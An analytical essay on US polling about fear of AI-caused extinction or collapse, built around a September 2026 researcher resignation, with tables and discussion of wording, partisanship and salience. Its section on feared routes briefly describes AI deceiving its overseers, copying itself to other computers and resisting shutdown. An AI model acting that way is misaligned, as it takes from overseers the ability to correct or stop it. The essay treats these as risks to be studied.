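# Is public fear of an AI-caused collapse of civilisation proportionate or an overreaction?

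## What would make fear of an AI catastrophe proportionate

Many people, especially in the United States, where most of the polling takes place, tell pollsters that artificial intelligence could end the human race. Some researchers, politicians and commentators call this a panic that will produce bad laws. Others think the public has the danger about right, or is still too calm. In September 2026, after years of argument among specialists, the danger became an ordinary political dispute within a few days.

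### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. In an interview the next day for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared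 the later effects of the pressure to race.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger nonetheless considers the risk from existing models low. He worries about later systems that improve themselves.

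By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *But he fails to answer the most essential question*). The Associated Press put the overnight audience at more than 100 million people (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Leike and Sharma had said similar things, so this post's larger audience was probably due more to timing and psychology than to any new argument.

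Politicians reacted within two days. Courtney Rozen of Reuters noted that the response was broader than after earlier warnings from laboratory staff and included lawmakers who seldom press hard on AI. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. But with four sitting days left before the midterm elections, House leaders instead scheduled a narrow bill on data centres.

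Some officials rejected the warning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race but not about extinction, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026).

### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

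People in this debate conflate three quite different outcomes. *Civilisational collapse* is a lasting, worldwide breakdown of the institutions and supply systems that keep most people alive, though some people could survive it. *Human extinction* is the death of every human being. *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to machines.

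Civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct. Suppose attackers use AI to disable electricity grids on every continent and wreck the large transformers, which take years to replace. Water pumps stop, refrigerated food and medicines spoil, banks cannot settle payments, and within a year most city dwellers have died or fled. Billions die, but farming communities that never depended much on the grid carry on. A century later, no working state is larger than a province. Whether this also counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors' descendants ever rebuild, which nobody alive at the time could know.

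An existential catastrophe could also happen without collapse or extinction. For example, AI systems could take permanent control of every government and army while the shops stay full and the population grows.

The September statements show how easily people conflate the outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who was then joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, expected that a superintelligence built without better alignment would permanently escape human control, in which case "most people could die". Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, but the deaths he describes fall short of extinction. Reports can also attach the same well-known estimate to different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel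 laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk, has given odds of 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presents these as the odds of human extinction, while Lichtenberg presents them as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe".

Researchers use the term *p(doom)* for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give this estimate without a date or an exact definition, so comparing two people's figures may not show whether they disagree about the risk. They may give the same figure for different predictions, or different figures only because they define "doom" differently.

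Most polls ask about extinction, so the evidence on fear of collapse is mostly indirect. Because extinction would also end every institution, a respondent who thinks extinction is likely must, to be consistent, think "collapse or worse" is at least as likely. But a respondent who thinks AI could never kill everyone may still expect it to wreck the food supply, and pollsters who ask only about extinction will count that person as unafraid.

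### The routes people fear

One feared route to catastrophe is deliberate misuse, in which an AI follows the instructions of people who intend harm. AI could make it much easier for a small group to design a biological weapon or to mount cyberattacks that cripple power, water and hospitals.

A different fear, and the one behind Coxon's post, is that people will lose control of AI. A sufficiently autonomous system pursuing aims its developers did not intend might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. Many researchers are most alarmed by the prospect of AI improving AI faster than people can follow, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

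A third possibility is *gradual erosion*, in which nothing dramatic happens. People and institutions hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, each step sensible enough on its own, until humans have lost control and can't easily regain it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The conventional view is that the risk is *decisive*, meaning that the catastrophe comes as one sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh cites Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, who held that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, *accumulative* path, in which smaller harms, usually classed as AI ethics or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

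The distinction affects who counts as afraid of an AI catastrophe. A voter who is very worried about disinformation, job losses and automated decisions nobody can appeal may never have pictured a machine uprising. If the accumulative account is right, that voter is worrying about early steps towards catastrophe. If only decisive risks are real, the voter's grievances may be entirely justified but have little to do with the end of civilisation.

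The difference between extinction and collapse also matters for judging the sceptics. The Next Web reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus responded to the September warnings by saying that he regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. That is a reasonable objection to fear of extinction, since killing every last person, including those on remote islands, is much harder than breaking the systems that feed most of them. It is a much weaker objection to fear of collapse, which might start with the cyberattacks Marcus himself considers a serious risk.

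### Three questions inside the word "overreaction"

To call the public's fear an overreaction is to answer at least three questions at once.

- *Belief.* Does the evidence support the probability that people assign to the outcome?
- *Worry.* Given that probability, are people about as troubled as it warrants?
- *Response.* Do the measures they want fit the size of the danger, its probability, how far the measures would reduce it, and what they would cost?

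An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Dana is forty, healthy, and manages a pharmacy in Ohio. She saw Hubinger's reply and would tell a pollster there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

She took her 10% from Hubinger. That isn't foolish, since most people get most of their risk figures from specialists, but her figure is only as good as his, and he offered it as a personal view. If the best reading of the evidence supported 1%, her estimate would be ten times too high.

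Dana thinks about AI for a few minutes a month and worries more about her electricity bill. Yet the 10% chance she gives a catastrophe over ten years is about 1% a year if spread evenly, well above a healthy forty-year-old's chance of dying from all other causes combined in a given year. She is strangely calm for someone who says she believes this. Either she doesn't quite believe her own number, or she has decided not to lose sleep over something she cannot change. The second would be sensible, but then an observer couldn't infer from her calm how likely she thinks the catastrophe is.

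She responds at the next election by voting for a county candidate who promises to block a data centre, hoping this will slow AI down. The developer builds it two counties away. Her county loses the tax revenue and the danger is unchanged, so her vote was disproportionate even if 10% is the right figure. Backing compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models might have been proportionate even if the right figure were 1%, provided the tests worked and cost little compared with what was at stake.

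So Dana's belief in a catastrophe is too strong, she worries less than that belief warrants, and she supports the wrong measure. The data centre vote does not show that her belief is absurd, nor does Hubinger's estimate justify the vote.

Real people's views are as mixed. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI, partly because it would spare their staff the work. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", yet he described the bill he was drafting with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as being about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) contrasted that bill with Sanders's pause and ban. Someone who accepted everything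 Coxon wrote might still prefer Cruz's bill if they thought a pause in one country would just shift the work to another. Trump's remark about losing the race concerns this third question as much as the first.

Marks wrote that the more senior employees at AI companies are, the more concerned they are, yet the companies keep building AI. He attributed this to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. If the insiders' stated beliefs are sincere, many of them regard their own industry's response as far too weak. Outsiders can fairly take the continued building as a sign that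 these beliefs are not so firm, or as a result of competitive pressure on people who do hold them.

### A forecast nobody can score

Even a carefully defined forecast of human extinction cannot be checked against a track record. Forecasters earn trust through *calibration*, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a meteorologist says "10% chance of rain" on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them, and anyone can check whether it did. Human extinction has never happened, and if it had, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who consults the record will therefore find no human extinction in it, however dangerous the past was.

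Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%, and everybody is still alive in 2036. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. An observer who began with no preference between them should now favour the second by only about 53 to 47, so ten years of survival would do little to settle a hundredfold disagreement. The lack of a disaster so far is also weak evidence against Hubinger's view, because he already thinks current models pose little risk.

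Dana may be misreading what these numbers mean. Axios explained in its piece on the extinction debate that, inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of planes. An aviation engineer would base such a figure on component tests and accident records, whereas Hubinger bases his on arguments about systems that don't exist yet and on what he has seen of current ones. That makes his figure weaker evidence than an engineering estimate, but it doesn't show that the true risk is smaller.

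Warnings of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes, but they can be appraised. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) goes too far in calling them "impossible to validate or appraise". People can ask whether the same forecasters have done well on nearer questions, whether AI systems already behave in the ways the arguments imply, and whether those arguments survive criticism. All of that evidence is indirect, and a good record at predicting next year's AI models may not carry over to predicting human extinction. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million has no more of a track record on extinctions than Hubinger has, and should give the same kind of reasons.

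## What polls have found and how wording changes the answer

Polls have put the share of Americans who see AI as a threat to humanity's survival at between 16% and 73%, depending on the question. Most of that range is probably due to differences between the questions, and much less to people changing their minds.

### One question since 2023

YouGov has the best record of how opinion has changed. For over three years it has asked Americans, in nearly the same words, how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When it first asked, in April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat).

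Two earlier questions in that survey could have frightened people. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other quoted an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later the company ran the poll again with 1,000 adult citizens, dropping the question on intelligence and leaving the letter until afterwards. It also placed AI in a list of nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, as 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned, so the order of the questions doesn't seem to have produced the figure.

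Concern then fell before rising again. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the company's figure as 36% for late November and early December 2024. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% at the start of April 2026.

Polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of roughly four points, so the rise between March and June 2025 could be partly noise. The drop from 46% to 36% is too big to be explained by noise, and the climb back probably is too. By spring 2026 Americans were about as concerned as they had been in spring 2023, although AI had become far more capable. These figures don't support the claim that panic has been building year after year, or the claim that the public has grown more worried as AI has improved.

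### What other pollsters asked

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked robots or AI, while 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. Yet two months later, 53% of respondents to a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI was likely to end humanity. The following summer, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, though nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues.

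All of these polls came before Coxon's post of 8 September 2026. The best-known figures came after it.

Between 13 and 15 September the firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico. According to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report by the news agency Anadolu carried in The Express Tribune, 17% answered "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, which together make the 63% reported in headlines. The categories, as Anadolu gives them, mix how certain people are with how large they think the risk is. Someone can be almost certain that AI *will* destroy humanity or only that it *could*, so the 17% may not all expect it to happen.

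CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That is a fear of losing control, but "harm people" covers far more than extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September and found that 73% of adults said they were concerned about human survival.

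YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides another September figure. It revisits the question from 2023 and compares liberals with conservatives. Its summary does not date the interviews, so some or all may have taken place before the post.

In the table, words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own and the rest are paraphrases. All the samples are American.

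| When | Poll and sample | Question | Answers | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 adult citizens | How concerned, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very 18%, somewhat 28% | 46% concerned |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov, via Nanji, 1,110 adults | Same | Very or somewhat | 36% concerned |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov, 1,128 adult citizens | Causes "most likely to cause human extinction", up to three | Eleven named causes, other, don't know | 16% pick robots or AI |
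| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | How likely AI is to end humanity | Likely | 53% likely |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 adult citizens | Same as April 2023 | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% | 45% concerned |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, via Jain, 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% likely |
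| September 2026 | YouGov, liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI ending humanity | Concerned | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First, via The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% | 63% at least moderate |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worried | Most |
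| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | How concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% | 73% concerned |

The question changed between April and September, so the rise from 45% to 73% in the last column may not reflect a jump in fear. The Quinnipiac University Poll did repeat one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% answered more harm, little different from March. The general view of everyday AI was therefore about the same after Coxon's post, whatever effect the post had on beliefs about extinction.

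### Why the figures differ

Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, could truthfully tell one pollster that he was very concerned and another that the risk was significant. But if asked whether extinction was *likely*, he could truthfully say no, because most people use the word to mean more probable than not. The Argument's 27% would then exclude him, even though he was one of the most alarming insiders in the September episode. Of the three common wordings, "likely" comes closest to measuring belief. People can agree that there is "a risk" at a lower probability, and how low depends on what each person means by "moderate".

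"Concerned" is also ambiguous. People can be concerned about something because they expect it to happen, or because it would be terrible if it did. YouGov's second 2023 poll asked about both concern and likelihood. For AI the results were almost the same, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it ending humanity and 44% calling that at least somewhat likely. The results differed more for some other causes. Only 42% were concerned about an act of God ending humanity, but 62% thought it at least somewhat likely. Presumably some believers expect the end and aren't troubled by it.

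More people agree when the question uses softer verbs. In an August 2023 YouGov survey of registered voters, reported by the radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI *could* someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Four months earlier, YouGov had found 46% of adults concerned that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. The gap of about thirty points is far larger than any change in the three-year trend. The wording differed in two ways, because the August question replaced "will" with "could" and asked about a threat to the human race rather than its end. A threat is a much weaker claim, as nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's phrase, "could potentially threaten", is softer still.

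None of the questions in the table sets a deadline. Somebody who expects machines to replace humanity in five hundred years can give the same answer as somebody who expects to die by 2030, though only the second is making a claim like Hubinger's. When YouGov did set deadlines in the 2023 poll, asking about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand.

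Naming a cause also makes people more concerned. Early in the same survey, before it mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear extinction is concerned about extinction. YouGov treats the result as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than the broader claim that contains it. Naming AI in any poll has some of the same effect.

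The answer options matter as much as the question. When people rate one danger at a time, they can say they worry about all of them. In 2023, one in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed, and 25% were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. When YouGov allowed only three picks in 2025, aliens fell to 2%. AI also fell, to 16%, but asteroids fell much less, from 37% to 22%. However, the three-pick format measures how people rank dangers, so someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous may leave it out because they rank three others higher.

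Offering "not sure" as an answer makes a surprisingly large difference. YouGov offered it in April 2026 and 18% chose it, while only about 2% gave no answer on human survival in the September Quinnipiac University Poll. Leaving these people out raises the concerned share from 45% to 54% in April, but only from 73% to 74% in September. The gap between the two polls therefore shrinks from 28 points to about 20 without any change in opinion. The rest could easily come from the wording "could potentially threaten", since a similar change of verb seems to have shifted answers in 2023. It could also come from Coxon's post. Nobody ran both wordings in the same month, so the two effects can't be separated.

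Finally, a poll's headline figure depends on which answers are added together. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counts the 26% who saw only a moderate risk as fearful, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) includes the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Counting only the strongest answer would have given 17% and 38%.

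### Who answers, and who pays

Pollsters also reach different people. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys, and gives some answers more weight so that the sample matches adult citizens in age, education, past votes and other traits. In April 2026 the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent could count almost a hundred times as much as another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, used a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited at random instead of volunteering.

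An opt-in panel might exaggerate fear of AI slightly. People who answer surveys online probably use AI more than average, and in 2023 YouGov found that 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Age may explain part of that difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and over.

Interviewing voters instead of all adults seems to matter less. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports 66% for registered voters and 63% for all adults in the same poll.

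In that survey, pollsters for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within the next few years, and gave as examples biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. People are likely to say yes to a question worded like that, so it's slightly surprising that only 63% did.

Other sponsors are more careful, but they still decide what people hear before they answer. The AI Policy Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, commissioned the August 2023 survey in which three-quarters of voters thought AI could someday threaten the human race. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The published questionnaire (AI Policy Institute, 2026) shows that before asking about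 government testing of AI models, the institute told respondents that the tests would cover help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses".

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, sponsored Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The 2,000 adults surveyed first read long descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. They read that many researchers think the step from one to the other could take "months or even weeks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits. 64% then opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to build it. But 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to go ahead. Respondents agreed with nearly every reason offered, for and against, so the 66% is weak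 evidence of concern about extinction in particular.

Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to call extinction a good reason to hold back (79%, against 48% of those with low scores). But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had followed the warnings of AI safety researchers would get those questions right, so the score partly measures exposure to one side of the argument.

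There is one proper experiment on how much the sponsors' choice of words matters. In 2023 YouGov randomly split its second sample between three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments attached, 61% with the open letter's warning, and 60% with the warning plus the critics' reply. With around 330 people in each group, those differences are well within sampling error. Yet the version with only the warning had won 69% support in the first poll, a few days earlier. Between the polls, YouGov had changed the order of its questions and the open letter had become slightly less fresh in the news. Either change may have affected support more than the arguments did.

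Sponsored polls therefore deserve suspicion, but they shouldn't be dismissed, because independent pollsters who have asked similar questions about regulation have got similar answers. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, a result as one-sided as any the AI Policy Institute has published.

### The political split

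In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction by AI, at 42% and 45% on the concern question. By September 2026, according to YouGov, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Any rise in concern since 2023 seems to have been mostly among liberals.

Some of the change came before Coxon's post. In April 2026, YouGov found that 31% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans were scared by advances in AI, and its survey about technology in general a month earlier found a gap in the same direction. As recently as late 2024, Democrats were more positive than Republicans on a related question. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats then had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

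After the post, the partisan gap was wide, though its size again depended on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of destruction.

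One earlier result points the other way. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for the three most likely causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But Democrats more often used their picks on climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans) and a pandemic (35%, compared with 19%), so the result doesn't show that Republicans were more afraid of AI.

A study by Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. That measure averaged sixteen worries, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so it could easily miss a political split in worry about extinction.

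The main change between 2023 and 2026 was political. Trump returned to office, made AI an economic priority and dismissed the warnings of extinction. Liberals and conservatives had the same evidence about the technology, but only liberals grew more worried, so at least one group must have been responding to something other than that evidence. It could be either group, since conservatives may have had good reasons to grow more worried but ignored them because Trump was president.

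The parties are closer on what to do about AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

### What people fear and what they want

The extinction figures don't show how people imagine extinction happening. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 2% volunteered "neither". Because people had to choose, many of the 52% may fear autonomous agents too. The CBS finding that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own suggests as much. Still, the public's main fear is closer to the misuse that Senator Cruz's bill is meant to address than to the loss of control that led Coxon to resign.

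Extinction is also far from the top when people name their strongest worries about AI. In April 2026, YouGov found that 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about privacy, 45% about jobs and 44% about harmful weapons, but only 18% about the end of the human race.

More people distrust the leaders of AI companies than doubt the sincerity of their warnings. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. The Express Tribune reports that about half of the Politico sample thought AI leaders who warn of humanity's end believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

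Large majorities want AI developed cautiously, and how drastic their answers sound depends heavily on the options they are given. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks and two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Hardly anyone favours carelessness, so the support for careful development isn't very informative. The low support for rapid development is more informative, because the pollsters had attached the best-known argument for speed to that option. The Rutgers pollsters made the lighter option easier to choose by describing minimal regulation as a way to promote innovation. In August 2026, 25% chose it and 59% chose strict regulation.

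The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing. In that poll, 48% wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough" and 31% wanted to continue for its benefits. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The most likely explanation is that many people who want slower progress choose a pause when they have no milder option. CBS likewise concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

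A politician who wants to pause advanced AI, as Sanders does, can cite either a 48% plurality or a 30% minority in favour, from polls in the same month. The 86% support for compulsory safety standards doesn't have this inconsistency, but it probably includes many people who would object to a particular standard once they saw what it cost.

### Outside the United States, and the missing question about collapse

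Most comparable polling from other countries is British, and it looks broadly similar. Since 2016, polls have asked British respondents to pick up to three most likely causes of extinction, and 5% chose robots or AI that first year. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a ten-point jump in the year ChatGPT became widely known. That would put Britain near the US figure of 16% from two years later.

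A softer question again produces a much higher figure in Britain, where YouGov found in 2025 that most people were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. But when YouGov asked Britons for their first thought about AI in 2023, 18% mentioned risks to humanity's survival and 50% mentioned everyday matters such as jobs (*Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*). After the September 2026 warnings, YouGov reported that worry was rising in Britain too (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

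Pollsters rarely, if ever, ask about civilisational collapse. The closest poll is probably King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Half of the British public expected AI to hit the economy harder than a normal recession, and one in five thought it would create civil unrest. Unrest is much less severe than collapse, and someone who fears collapse from an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid might not mention unrest over jobs.

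Another partial substitute comes from YouGov's April 2026 American survey, in which 57% said they were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, three times the share very concerned about extinction. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, those people are worried about the early stages of a catastrophe, and every poll in the table would miss them.

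## Whether poll answers show settled worry

In The Argument's early summer 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. Jain reports that 25% of the voters called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues.

Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, only about 2% of the sample, or roughly sixty people, both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat wider or nil. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't expect extinction, and were presumably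 thinking of jobs or data centres.

Other polls from the same months also found that few voters put AI first. The polling firm Echelon Insights regularly asks voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of sixteen. In Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 3% picked AI as one of their two, compared with 4% in both Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In July, 45% picked the cost of living and 30% picked political corruption. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) let people answer in their own words, and too few named AI for it to get its own category.

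But the environment and climate change together got only 6% in the July poll, and that doesn't mean Americans don't believe in climate change. Questions about top issues measure *salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. A long-term danger can rank low because people have more immediate worries, such as paying for this week's groceries.

### Why the belief doesn't become a priority

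The belief may be shallow. A voter hears the question, remembers a film or a headline, says "likely" and forgets about it. If that is common, many people would change their answer within a few months, and answers would depend heavily on the wording. Those who say "likely" would also behave much like those who don't, which fits the tiny difference in The Argument's poll.

Or people may believe it and feel powerless. They have little reason to make AI a voting issue if neither party offers a remedy, and the Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. If this explanation is right, the belief should stay steady from one interview to the next, and AI should rise in the rankings once a credible candidate promises to act on it. Believers who think government could reduce the danger should also rank AI higher than those who think it couldn't.

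Jain and a colleague at The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, favour a third explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. On this view, people's priorities should change suddenly after an event. Jain's team also found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two they consider most exposed to AI. That finding fits the explanation, but people have worried about factory robots for decades, so AI may not be why voters didn't oppose a ban in manufacturing.

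All three explanations could be true of different people, but they have different implications for whether the public is overreacting. If the belief is shallow, the 27% figure overstates how many people are afraid. If people feel powerless or think the danger is distant, they may sincerely hold the belief despite their calm.

### Whether AI rose as an issue after September

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, brought the dangers of AI more publicity than they had ever had, but voters' main concern was still the economy. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading concerns. *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) reports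 that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves at most about three in ten who named any other issue, including AI.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives an October figure from an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, 35% of whom counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. People could evidently choose many issues, since 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living and 64% the Iran war. The 35% therefore can't be compared with the 4% and 6% from earlier polls, which allowed only two choices. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a survey from the previous winter, can't be used to measure a rise either, because respondents named up to five problems unprompted. AI wasn't among the ten most common answers, but people name fewer things from memory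 than they tick on a list. The 35% does show that AI mattered to a good many voters, though it is unclear how much of that was new after September.

AI became an election issue through data centres. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. In the Ohio Senate race, where data centres were a campaign issue, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed them backed the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown. That doesn't show that the issue won Brown votes, since many of these people may have been voting Democratic anyway. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote.

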